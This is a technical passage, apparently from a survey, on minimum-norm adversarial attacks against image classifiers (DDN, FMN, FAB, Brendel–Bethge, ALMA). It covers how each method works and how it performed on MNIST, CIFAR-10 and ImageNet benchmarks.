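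The two short Carlini–Wagner versions did worse than DDN on every dataset, even though Rony and colleagues tuned their step size and starting weight for each dataset and kept DDN's settings fixed. The gap was widest for targeted attacks. When the target was the hardest class to reach for each MNIST image, the one-weight version succeeded 32% of the time and DDN 100%, both with 100 steps. With its full budget, the Carlini–Wagner attack caught up with DDN on MNIST and was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, where its average distance for the hardest class was 0.391, compared with 0.405 for DDN with 1,000 iterations.

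Results on adversarially trained networks were mixed too. On the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, the median distance was 1.90 for DDN and 2.11 for Carlini–Wagner. But DDN missed some small perturbations that the other attacks found. At an ℓ2 size of 1.5, robust accuracy was 69.9% under DDN alone and 67.3% under DDN, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool combined.

The full search used the settings that Carlini and Wagner had published, and other settings can change which attack performs better. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, tried up to 96 combinations of settings for the Carlini–Wagner attack and also tuned DDN. They ran every combination five times per image. The table gives their median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks.

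| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Small ImageNet pictures, trained with logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Here the tuned Carlini–Wagner attack won clearly on ImageNet, where it had lost before. The two studies attacked different ImageNet networks, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal. But no combination of settings brought Carlini–Wagner close to DDN on the first two MNIST networks.

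DDN's main practical advantage is that it works reasonably well without tuning. Rony and colleagues entered it in the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where it came first among untargeted attacks even though competitors had no access to the target networks' gradients. It is also fast enough for adversarial training, which was one of the reasons Rony and colleagues developed it.

### From DDN to FMN

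DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, also adjusts the radius during the search, but works for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Each iteration updates the radius and takes a gradient step within it, so it resembles a step of PGD with a changing radius.

FMN needs no initial radius. Until it finds a misclassified image, it estimates how far away the boundary is and sets

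ε = ‖δ‖p + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m(x + δ)‖q,

where m is the margin and ℓq is the dual norm. The first term is the distance already covered, and the second is the linear estimate of the distance that remains. For the toy classifier with a margin of 0.07 and weights (0.3, −0.4, 0), the first ℓ2 radius is 0.14. DDN would start at 1 and need about 40 iterations to shrink that far.

After the first success, FMN follows DDN's rule, multiplying the radius by 1 − γ when the network misclassifies the current image and by 1 + γ when it does not. When shrinking, it also never leaves the radius larger than the smallest successful perturbation so far. Unlike in DDN, γ decreases during the run:

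γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

where k is the current iteration and K the total. With γ₀ = 0.05 and γ_K = 0.0001, the radius changes by about 2.5% per iteration halfway through, 0.7% after three quarters of the run and 0.01% at the end. DDN keeps jumping by 5% across the boundary, while FMN's jumps die out.

For the gradient step, FMN uses the margin instead of cross-entropy. It scales the gradient to ℓ2 length α, whatever the norm of the attack, and moves against it. If the perturbation is now larger than ε, FMN projects it back to the nearest perturbation of size ε. It then clips the pixels. The table shows what each projection does to the length-1 step (−0.6, 0.8, 0) in the toy classifier. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, ε is the estimated distance to the boundary.

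| Norm | Projection | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | keep the ε largest changes and undo the rest | 1 | (0, 0.8, 0) |
| ℓ1 | reduce all changes by the same amount, stopping at zero, until they sum to ε | 0.175 | (0, 0.175, 0) |
| ℓ2 | shorten the whole perturbation to length ε | 0.14 | (−0.084, 0.112, 0) |
| ℓ∞ | limit every change to ε | 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) |

Before clipping, each of the last three results is the smallest perturbation in its norm that reaches the linear boundary. The step was the same each time, so only the projection determined whether the change was sparse or spread out.

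DDN would have trouble with these norms because it always rescales the perturbation to the full radius, even when the perturbation is shorter. According to Pintor and colleagues, this stops the attack from exploring nearby points to find a good direction, especially in sparse norms. FMN does not change a perturbation that is within the radius.

FMN can also start from an image that the network assigns to another class. It then takes ten bisection steps between that image and the original to get close to the boundary, and uses the remaining iterations to refine the perturbation.

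### How well FMN performs

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, six of them defended. They compared it with DDN and Carlini–Wagner for ℓ2, and with two attacks that move along the decision boundary, FAB (for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and Brendel–Bethge (for all four norms). They gave every attack at least 1,000 forward passes. Counting forward passes is fairer than counting iterations because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, some attacks call the network several times per iteration.

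The table covers four of the networks. Each cell shows FMN's median distance for untargeted attacks, then the smallest median among the other attacks. For each image, Pintor and colleagues ran every attack 10 to 16 times with different settings or starting points and kept the best result.

| Norm | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, adversarially trained | MNIST, trained for provable robustness | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
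|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 7; 7 | 9; 8 | 5; 94 | 8; 8 |
| ℓ1 | 5.57; 6.26 | 2.95; 3.08 | 1.96; 5.44 | 3.04; 3.75 |
| ℓ2 | 1.41; 1.43 | 1.23; 1.34 | 0.94; 0.79 | 0.61; 0.63 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.134; 0.138 | 0.339; 0.330 | 0.404; 0.402 | 0.032; 0.032 |

FMN's advantage was most consistent in ℓ1. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, most differences were only a few per cent, and DDN did better on the network trained for provable robustness. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images slow FMN's first steps on such networks.

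The ℓ0 results for that network show how a weak attack can make the less robust of two networks look more robust. The Brendel–Bethge attack needed to change 94 pixels, compared with 7 for the undefended network, so the defence seemed to help greatly. FMN changed the defended network's decision with 5 pixels. The training had made the network about three times as robust in ℓ∞, the norm it was designed for, but slightly less robust in ℓ0.

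Running an attack a dozen times per image takes a lot of computation, so Pintor and colleagues also chose one configuration per attack for all images. All the attacks got worse, but FMN usually by less. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, its median ℓ1 norm rose from 2.95 to 4.18, while the best competing attack's reached almost 50. FMN still depends on its settings, as its median ℓ0 norm on the same network rose from 9 pixels to 33.

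FMN also ran quickly. For ℓ∞ on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it took 25 milliseconds per forward pass, compared with 61 for Brendel–Bethge and 85 for FAB, which both solve a harder geometric problem in every step. For ℓ2, FMN took 25 milliseconds and DDN took 24. On the same network, DDN came within 10% of its final distance after 13 forward passes, and FMN after 28.

At a given budget, a minimum-norm attack could succeed less often than a fixed-budget attack run at that budget. Pintor and colleagues checked this by comparing FMN with PGD on two undefended ImageNet networks, again with 1,000 forward passes. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, FMN succeeded on about 66% of images and PGD on about 62%. FMN's success rate was 7 to 9 percentage points higher in ℓ1, and in ℓ∞ it was higher on one network and equal on the other. This version of PGD used a fixed step size, so the test did not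 include the strongest fixed-budget attacks.

Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that FMN consistently finds smaller perturbations than other attacks only in ℓ0 and ℓ1. They write that in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it "only rivals the performance of other attacks", especially on robust models that may have obfuscated gradients. To find better directions, they suggest averaging the gradient over several slightly altered copies of the image.

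A later comparison in the revised version of *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) supports this assessment for ℓ2. The table gives geometric means of the success rates and median ℓ2 distances over four MNIST, three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 40%; undefined | 100%; 0.40 | 99.8%; 0.57 |
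| DDN, 100 iterations | 98.5%; 1.86 | 100%; 0.43 | 99.7%; 0.51 |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 99.8%; 1.61 | 100%; 0.42 | 99.9%; 0.50 |
| FMN, 100 iterations | 71%; 3.18 | 99.9%; 0.43 | 99.4%; 0.38 |
| FMN, 1,000 iterations | 96%; 1.77 | 99.8%; 0.40 | 99.6%; 0.36 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack has no MNIST median because it succeeded on only 3% of images for one network trained for provable robustness. FMN beat DDN by more than a quarter on ImageNet but was less reliable on MNIST, especially with 100 iterations, so neither can safely replace the other.

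Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, compared FMN with two fixed-budget ℓ1 attacks on six undefended networks. FMN had the highest success rate on both ImageNet networks, while the ℓ1 version of APGD, an automatic variant of PGD, had the highest on all four CIFAR networks.

Shirian and colleagues also limited how much the attacks could change any single value. For FMN, they only had to replace the projection. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ℓ1 budget of 20, FMN's success rate fell from 89.7% to 88.8% when no value could change by more than 8/255. Across the three attacks, applying the limit during the search gave success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping the finished perturbations, because an attack that meets the limit at every step can move to other pixels the change that clipping would simply remove.

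### Tuning FMN for each network

FMN's inventors fixed its loss, optimiser and step-size schedule in advance. In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) varied all three on nine adversarially robust CIFAR-10 networks, using the ℓ∞ norm. With the logit-based loss, average robust accuracy at 8/255 was between 64% and 68% for every optimiser and schedule they tried. With cross-entropy, it was between 83% and 96%. AutoAttack's figure for the same networks was 64%, so a poor configuration of FMN could greatly overstate their robustness.

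Cross-entropy can work in an attack with a moving radius, as it does in DDN. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, changed other parts of FMN, and cross-entropy then ranked among the three best configurations for two of nine CIFAR-10 networks. The failures in 2023 probably came from how cross-entropy interacted with the rest of the attack.

HO-FMN (hyperparameter optimisation for FMN) offers three losses, three optimisers and two schedules. Only one of the optimisers needs a separate schedule, so there are twelve usable combinations. The losses are the margin, cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio, which divides the margin by a gap between high-ranking logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, which makes it easier to find a step size that suits different networks.

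For each combination, HO-FMN runs 32 trials on images set aside for tuning and looks for the settings that give the smallest median perturbation. It uses widely spread settings for the first eight trials. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the median from the settings, and uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose the settings for each remaining trial, a procedure known as Bayesian optimisation.

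Mura and colleagues also simplified FMN. They dropped the initial estimate of the distance to the boundary and start the radius at infinity instead. The estimate would require an extra backward pass with other losses, and in preliminary tests it had sped up the first steps but made little difference to the final result. In ℓ∞, the basic gradient step now moves every value by the same amount.

The HO-FMN paper tested its method in ℓ∞ on twelve robust networks, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, with 1,000 test images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the best of the three top-ranked configurations lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points compared with the original FMN. The most dependable configuration kept the original's plain gradient descent and cosine schedule but used the difference-of-logits ratio as its loss. It ranked among the top three for all nine CIFAR-10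 networks and first for six.

Mura and colleagues also report that HO-FMN beat APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks. That count compares the best of three HO-FMN configurations with the best of two APGD versions, all measured on the test images. With only the configuration that ranked first in tuning, HO-FMN won on four networks, tied on one and lost on four. Many of these differences are small, and 0.1 percentage points is a single image. The ImageNet evidence is clearer, because the first-ranked configuration alone beat APGD on all three networks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

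HO-FMN has a clearer advantage for computing a whole robustness curve. Mura and colleagues turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack by running it at five budgets per image, halving the search interval each time. On 128 images, this took 18 to 20 seconds and gave a median distance of 0.054, while one run of the tuned FMN took about 5 seconds and gave 0.053. The difference in distance means little, because halving an interval from 0 to 32/255 five times locates the distance only to within about 0.004.

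The 5 seconds also exclude tuning, which took 263 seconds for one combination on the same number of images. At that rate, tuning all twelve combinations takes more than 50 minutes, and it must be repeated for each new network. Tuning is therefore worthwhile mainly for attacking many images on the same network.

### A moving radius for APGD

Scionis and colleagues built the moving radius into APGD itself, so it can be used to get minimum distances without repeated runs. Their attack, APGDmin, covers the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

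APGD, which two of AutoAttack's four attacks use with different losses, improves on plain PGD mainly by adjusting its step size automatically. APGDmin combines APGD's gradient updates with FMN's method of controlling the radius. The radius starts at the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, shrinks towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation after each success, and grows otherwise. The rate of change decays along a cosine curve.

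A step size that suits a large radius can be too long for a small one, so APGDmin multiplies the step size by the ratio of the new radius to the old. If the radius falls from 0.04 to 0.03, the step size also falls by a quarter. At checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example so far, which concentrates the rest of the search around that example.

In ℓ1, APGDmin also handles the pixel range better than FMN. In the toy classifier, the second value is 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1. FMN projects its step of (−0.6, 0.8, 0) onto a radius of 0.175, which gives (0, 0.175, 0), and then clips this to (0, 0.1, 0). The margin is still 0.03, and another step of length 1 ends at the same point, so FMN makes no progress until its step size falls below 0.375. APGDmin instead uses the exact projection from the ℓ1 version of APGD, which enforces the radius and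 the pixel range together. For the same step, this projection gives (−0.075, 0.1, 0), which uses the whole radius and reduces the margin to 0.0075.

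## How the FAB and Brendel–Bethge attacks follow the boundary

DDN and FMN search by changing the size of the perturbation. The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack and the Brendel–Bethge attack, both published in 2019, instead estimate where the decision boundary lies and move along it towards the original image. FAB, by Croce and Hein, starts at the original image and refines DeepFool's linear steps. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts on the far side of the boundary, from an image that the network misclassifies.

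### How FAB improves on DeepFool

FAB linearises the network and chooses a rival class in the same way as DeepFool. It differs in how it projects the image, how it stays close to the original, and what it does after crossing the boundary.

FAB finds the nearest point that lies both on the hyperplane and within the pixel range, rather than projecting first and clipping the pixels afterwards. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, this takes about as much computation as sorting the pixel values. Sometimes no valid image lies on the hyperplane. For example, if the toy classifier's constant were 0.5 instead of 0.28, its margin would be at least 0.1 for every valid input. FAB then moves as close to the hyperplane as the pixel range allows, here to (0, 1, 0.2).

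To stay close to the original, FAB projects two points onto the hyperplane, the current image xᵢ and the original image x₀. The first projection is the shortest way to the estimated boundary, and the second is the point on that boundary nearest to the original. If δ and δ₀ are the two displacements, the next image is

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)(xᵢ + ηδ) + α(x₀ + ηδ₀), with α = min(‖δ‖p / (‖δ‖p + ‖δ₀‖p), α_max),

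clipped to the pixel range. The factor η is slightly above 1 and helps the image cross the boundary. The weight α is small when the current image is already close to the boundary. Croce and Hein limit it because the linear approximation is accurate only near xᵢ, and the original image may be far away. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used η = 1.05 and α_max = 0.1 for every norm. With that cap, the formula matters only when the current image is at least nine times as close to the hyperplane as the original is. Otherwise α is simply 0.1.

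When the new image is misclassified, FAB records it, moves it 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so the search keeps returning to the boundary at new points.

After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between the original and the closest misclassified image, x_out. Let g be the logit of the wrong class minus that of the correct class, which is positive at x_out and negative at x₀. If g changed at a constant rate along the line, it would be zero at

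x_out − (x_out − x₀) · g(x_out) / (g(x_out) − g(x₀)).

FAB computes g at this point, replaces whichever end of the line has the same sign of g with the point, and repeats the calculation. It does this three times, using one forward pass each time.

FAB can also restart from random points. Their distance from the original is half that of the best perturbation so far.

### The ellipse again

On the ellipse, a line search would cut DeepFool's distance from 0.447 to 0.353, close to the minimum of 0.350. FAB's three trial points on that line are at distances of 0.334, 0.352 and 0.353.

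However, all three lie just inside the ellipse, so they would not replace the misclassified point. This happens whenever g rises at an increasing rate along the line. The step back helps more in this example. With the usual settings, FAB's first iteration overshoots to 0.470 and the step back brings it to 0.423. The second iteration then crosses the boundary at 0.354.

In that second iteration, the projection of the original image lies at 0.352, so giving it all the weight would have worked slightly better. But the ellipse is smooth, and a network's boundary may bend sharply between the two projections.

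### What each change contributes

Croce and Hein tested partial versions of FAB in ℓ∞ on an adversarially trained MNIST network. Even without the step back, mixing the two projections gave lower robust accuracy than DeepFool. Among versions with the step back, those that mixed the projections did better than those that didn't, both from a single start and with 100 restarts.

At a budget of 0.35, DeepFool left a robust accuracy of 89.8%, one run of FAB left 48.7%, and FAB with 100 restarts left 23.8%, so the restarts account for a substantial part of the improvement over DeepFool. All the partial versions appear to use the exact projection, so the test does not isolate its contribution. PGD with 100 restarts was stronger than FAB on this network, leaving 13.8%.

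### Why the scale of the logits does not matter

Suppose we multiply all the logits by a positive number a. For a rival class k and the original class c, FAB's hyperplane consists of the points z where

fₖ(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ) + (∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ))·(z − xᵢ) = 0.

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant a doesn't change FAB's output if the starting points are the same. In the equation for each linearized boundary, the logit gap and the gradient term both become a times as large, so the hyperplane stays the same. FAB estimates the distance to each hyperplane by dividing the logit gap by the norm of a gradient difference, so a cancels and FAB chooses the same class. The projections and α don't change either, because they depend only on the hyperplane, the pixel range, the original image and the current iterate. The predicted labels also stay the same, so FAB steps back in the same iterations.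 The constant cancels in the final search too.

Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the logit differences nor the gradients, so it has no effect either.

PGD with the cross-entropy loss lacks this property, because large logits can make the gradient of the loss round to zero, as in defensive distillation. The ℓ∞ version of PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it can follow even a tiny gradient, but it doesn't change the image when the gradient is exactly zero.

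Croce and Hein demonstrated the difference on a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues, which replaces the usual training loss. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using PGD with their own loss. The table shows robust accuracy at the same budget under other attacks. "Rescaled" means that Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million.

| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
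|---|---|---|
| PGD, original logits | a tenth of the budget | 90.2% |
| PGD, original logits | half the budget | 90.2% |
| PGD, rescaled logits | a tenth of the budget | 12.9% |
| PGD, rescaled logits | half the budget | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | none to set | 0.3% |

Rescaling removed most of the apparent robustness without changing any of the network's decisions. The defence offered almost no protection by itself, but someone who ran only standard PGD would have thought it excellent.

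### FAB against other attacks

The main comparison covered three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with five budgets per network and norm. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over each norm's 30 cases. The last column leaves out the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ2, without one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB, 100 restarts | 45.5% | 29.5% | 35.6% | 39.6% |
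| FAB, 10 restarts | 46.2% | 33.3% | 36.4% | 40.0% |
| Linear Region Attack | – | – | 37.0% | 40.3% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 46.1% | 49.5% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | – | – | 45.1% | 40.9% |
| EAD | – | 35.8% | – | – |
| DeepFool | 58.8% | – | 56.1% | 49.2% |

(The Linear Region Attack is an earlier method that Croce and Hein helped develop and that hardly scales to large networks.)

In ℓ2, FAB's lead of 9.5 percentage points over Carlini–Wagner shrinks to 1.3 without that one network. Its lead in ℓ1 also disappears, with EAD (32.6%) doing slightly better than FAB with 10 restarts (33.8%). FAB's advantage over these attacks is therefore small on most networks and very large on the one where they fail.

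That failure matters because the network had seemed robust in ℓ2. At a perturbation size of 1.5, its robust accuracy was 77.6% under Carlini–Wagner and 77.0% under PGD, but only 12.2% under FAB with 100 restarts. Even the three attacks that Rony and colleagues combined had left an MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 67.3%.

FAB saves time because a single run covers all budgets. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in ℓ2, FAB took 20 minutes with 10 restarts and 3.4 hours with 100. Carlini–Wagner took about an hour, and PGD with 100 restarts took 8.9 hours for five budgets. PGD could save time by skipping images it has already broken at a smaller budget, but Croce and Hein expected FAB with 10 restarts to remain much faster. For a single budget, PGD with 100 restarts would take about 1.8 hours, roughly half as long as FAB with 100.

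FAB did less well on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. Croce and Hein attacked three networks at five budgets each, with 10 restarts per attack in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and 5 in ℓ1. Average robust accuracy was 26.9% under PGD and 27.8% under FAB in ℓ∞, and 31.8% and 33.2% in ℓ2. FAB did better only in ℓ1, with 38.1% against PGD's 40.6%. The comparison somewhat favored PGD, because Croce and Hein had searched for good step sizes on several networks, while FAB has no step size to choose. They did change two FAB settings for this dataset, raising η to 1.3 and lowering α_max to 0.05.

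### Attacking one class at a time

Like DeepFool, FAB needs a gradient for every class in every iteration. For a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture, that means 1,000 gradients of 150,528 values each, or about 600 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic.

Even ten classes add noticeable computation. Croce and Hein counted two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, reasoning that one backward pass can in principle compute all the gradients. Cinà and colleagues measured AdvLib's version of FAB on CIFAR-10 and found that a run typically made 360 forward and 1,620 backward passes. That is nine backward passes for every two forward passes, which is consistent with computing one gradient per rival class. At this rate, their limit of 2,000 passes allows only about 180 iterations.

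The targeted version of FAB chooses one rival class in advance and moves towards the boundary with that class, so it needs only the gradient of one logit difference, however many classes there are. The first run uses the class with the second-highest score, and each restart uses the next class in the ranking. Any misclassification counts as a success, even if the image ends up in another class.

The targeted version can also find smaller perturbations. When Croce and Hein used it with the ten highest-ranked classes, it nearly always gave lower robust accuracy than ordinary FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but ordinary FAB was nearly always better on MNIST. AutoAttack, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes as widely adopted, includes the targeted version.

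### Walking along the boundary from outside

The Brendel–Bethge attack grew out of an attack that uses no gradients. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Brendel, Rauber and Bethge started from a misclassified image and took random steps along the boundary, each followed by a small step towards the original if the image was still misclassified. This attack needs only the predicted labels, but it progresses slowly because it has to find a good direction by trial and error.

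Brendel and colleagues kept the route and used gradients to choose the direction. They start from the dataset image nearest to the original that the network assigns to another class. Up to ten bisection steps between the two images then locate the boundary. From a point x̃ near it, the attack chooses the step s that solves

minimise ‖x̃ + s − x₀‖p subject to ∇m(x̃)·s = −m(x̃), ‖s‖₂² ≤ r and x̃ + s ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

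The first condition puts the next image on the linear approximation of the boundary, where the margin m is zero. The second keeps the step within a trust region, an area small enough for that approximation to hold. The region's size r is the attack's only important setting. Among the steps that meet the conditions, the attack takes the one that ends closest to the original image. General-purpose solvers were too slow and unstable for this problem, so Brendel and colleagues derived their own for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

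Without the limit on s, the solution would be the projection of the original image onto the hyperplane. To guard against errors in the linear approximation, Brendel–Bethge limits how far the image can move towards this projection, while FAB mixes the projection in with a weight of at most 0.1.

On the ellipse, suppose the attack starts from (1, 2). Bisection leads to (1, 0.866), which is 0.366 from the original point. If r allows steps of just over 0.1, the next two steps reduce the distance to 0.352 and then 0.350, which matches the exact minimum to three decimal places.

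Brendel and colleagues also expected following the boundary to help against gradient masking. An attack that starts from the original image may have to cross a region where the gradients are useless, while their attack stays near the boundary, where they considered gradients most likely to be reliable. Scaling the logits doesn't change the attack's steps, because it multiplies both sides of the first condition by the same number.

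### Results of the Brendel–Bethge attack

The comparison used six networks and 1,000 images per network. For ℓ2, the table gives the median distance, with the better of Carlini–Wagner and DDN in the first column. For ℓ∞, it gives robust accuracy at a budget Brendel and colleagues chose so that the best attack would leave roughly half the images correctly classified. The ℓ∞ competitor is the better of PGD and PGD with the Adam optimiser.

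| Network | ℓ2: best competitor | ℓ2: Brendel–Bethge | ℓ∞: best competitor | ℓ∞: Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 1.59 | 1.15 | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| MNIST, provable defence | 1.95 | 1.62 | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.07 | 1.07 | 31.3% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.73 | 0.72 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Small ImageNet pictures, trained with logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.09 | 53.3% | 42.5% |
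| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 50.2% | 37.0% |

The first row is for the same MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. Under FAB, the network's robust accuracy was 65.4% at a perturbation size of 1 and 12.2% at 1.5, which is consistent with the median of 1.15. Two attacks that approach the boundary from opposite sides therefore found similar distances, well below those Carlini–Wagner found.

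The gains were larger in the sparse norms. EAD's median ℓ1 perturbations were between 1.1 and 5.1 times as large as those of Brendel–Bethge. In ℓ0, Brendel–Bethge changed 7 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, while JSMA changed 107. In targeted attacks, Brendel–Bethge did worse than another method in only one case, the ℓ∞ attack on the logit-pairing network, where it reduced accuracy to 0.9% and PGD with Adam reduced it to 0.6%.

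Using one setting and one repetition per image, instead of the best of several, reduced the attack's performance by 15% to 19%, about as much as for PGD and Carlini–Wagner. But making r a hundred times too large or too small worsened its performance by less than 15%, whereas a tenfold error in the step size made Carlini–Wagner almost 50% worse. In ℓ2, the attack generally came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred.

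### The cost of a misclassified start

PGD did slightly better than Brendel–Bethge in the first few queries, which Brendel–Bethge uses to reach the boundary. The attack has a bigger problem when it can't find a misclassified image to start from. The nearest image of another class is a reliable starting point, but finding one requires a dataset and the network's predictions on it. Brendel and colleagues also suggested starting from random noise or the output of another attack.

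In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, the lack of a suitable starting point seems to have ruined Brendel–Bethge's results. The table covers their five CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ2, with FAB from AdvLib and the other two attacks from Foolbox. Scores are again relative to the smallest perturbations any tested attack found. The last two columns give Brendel–Bethge's success rate and, for comparison, the share of images the network misclassifies without any attack.

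| Network | FAB score | DDN score | Brendel–Bethge score | Brendel–Bethge success | Misclassified anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.9% | 98.0% | 26.5% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Certified defence | 86.1% | 88.7% | 40.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 97.4% | 97.9% | 78.5% | 81.6% | 10.1% |
| Gradient obfuscation | 1.2% | 83.2% | 4.3% | 34.6% | 34.5% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 95.6% | 96.6% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 7.6% |

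On four of the networks, Brendel–Bethge succeeded on almost no images except those the network already misclassified. It made more than 600 forward passes per image on these networks, but on average at most two backward passes to compute gradients. It probably used up the forward passes searching for a misclassified starting point. On the remaining network it usually found one, and scored 78.5% in ℓ2 and 90.7% in ℓ∞. The original code had a related fault and crashed unless every image in a batch had a misclassified starting point.

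These scores are little help in judging how well the attack follows the boundary after reaching it. In the earlier comparison by Pintor and colleagues, the attack was competitive with FMN in several norms.

FAB's scores show a different weakness. On four networks it averaged 94.0% in ℓ2, close to DDN's 95.3%, and 97.8% in ℓ∞, compared with 98.3% for a targeted version of APGD, the top-ranked attack. But on the network with gradient obfuscation it scored 1.2% in ℓ2 and 0.6% in ℓ∞. This result lowers its ℓ2 average to 75.4% and keeps it out of the top five.

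FAB found misclassified images for 98.2% of the inputs on that network in ℓ2, but they were far from the originals. The defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the logits can jump when the input changes slightly, and the gradient does not reflect those jumps. FAB uses the gradient to set the length of its steps, so a misleading gradient can move the image far from the original. DeepFool sets its step length the same way and also scored about 1%. Croce and Hein describe FAB as robust to gradient masking, but their invariance proof covers only masking caused by the scale of the logits.

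An attack with a low average score can still be useful in combination with others. Scionis and colleagues (2026) object that benchmarks like this one judge each attack in isolation, although an attack that fails on one network can find the smallest perturbation for some images on another. Brendel–Bethge could benefit more directly from a combination, by starting from an adversarial image that a faster attack has found.

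## How the ALMA and primal-dual attacks learn the penalty weight

FAB and Brendel–Bethge need a separate geometric solver for each norm. The Carlini–Wagner objective can use any distance that has a gradient, but the attack repeats its whole search for each penalty weight it tries. ALMA and the primal-dual attacks also use a penalty, but they adjust its weight during a single search.

### The multiplier as the right weight

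In the one-pixel example, the attack minimises δ² while the margin, 2 − 4δ, must fall to zero. Suppose the penalty is simply μ times the margin, without the cut-off at zero. The sum

δ² + μ(2 − 4δ)

is smallest at δ = 2μ, so only μ = 0.25 puts the solution exactly on the boundary at 0.5. This value is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, and it equals the threshold that the Carlini–Wagner weight had to reach. It also gives the price of a stricter requirement. Asking for a margin of −0.1 instead of zero raises the squared distance by about 0.25 × 0.1.

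An attack does not know the multiplier in advance, but it can correct a wrong guess. If the margin is still positive, the weight is too small, and if the margin is well below zero, the weight is too large. Augmented Lagrangian methods build on this. Write h for the margin. They minimise

δ² + μh + (ρ/2)h²,

then replace μ with μ + ρh and minimise again. (For an inequality constraint, the penalty levels off once h is far enough below zero, which does not happen here.) Starting from μ = 0 with ρ = 1, the first solution is 0.444 and μ becomes 0.222. The next two solutions are 0.494 and 0.499, and μ rises to 0.247 and then 0.2497. With μ fixed at zero, the squared term alone would stop short of 0.5 for every finite ρ, and a very large ρ makes the problem hard to solve numerically.

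This textbook method runs a separate minimisation before each update of μ. The one-pixel problem has a formula for the minimum, but an attack on a neural network needs many gradient steps to get near the minimum. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues found the method too slow compared with attacks that finish in a few hundred iterations. The method also needs a rule for when to stop each minimisation, so its total number of iterations is unpredictable.

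### One iteration of ALMA

Their attack, ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks), updates the perturbation and the multiplier together in every iteration. Instead of the raw margin, its constraint uses a version of the difference-of-logits ratio:

y = margin / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

For the picture with logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −2 for "truck", y is 0.5/6.1, or 0.082. This ratio does not depend on the scale of the logits, so the multiplier the attack needs does not either.

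Each iteration has three steps:

1. Run the network on the current image and compute y.
2. Update the multiplier μ using the slope of the penalty function at y.
3. Take a gradient step on the distance plus the penalty, then clip the pixels to their valid range.

The penalty function is

P(y) = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y ≥ 0, and μy/(1 − ρy) if y < 0.

The penalty's slope is exactly μ at the decision boundary, larger while the image is still classified correctly, and smaller once it is misclassified. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 1.17 at y = 0.082 and 0.85 at y = −0.082, where the network misclassifies the image by the same ratio. Rony, Granger and colleagues preferred this function to the more common squared penalty because its slope changes faster, which matters when μ must reach a suitable value within a few hundred updates.

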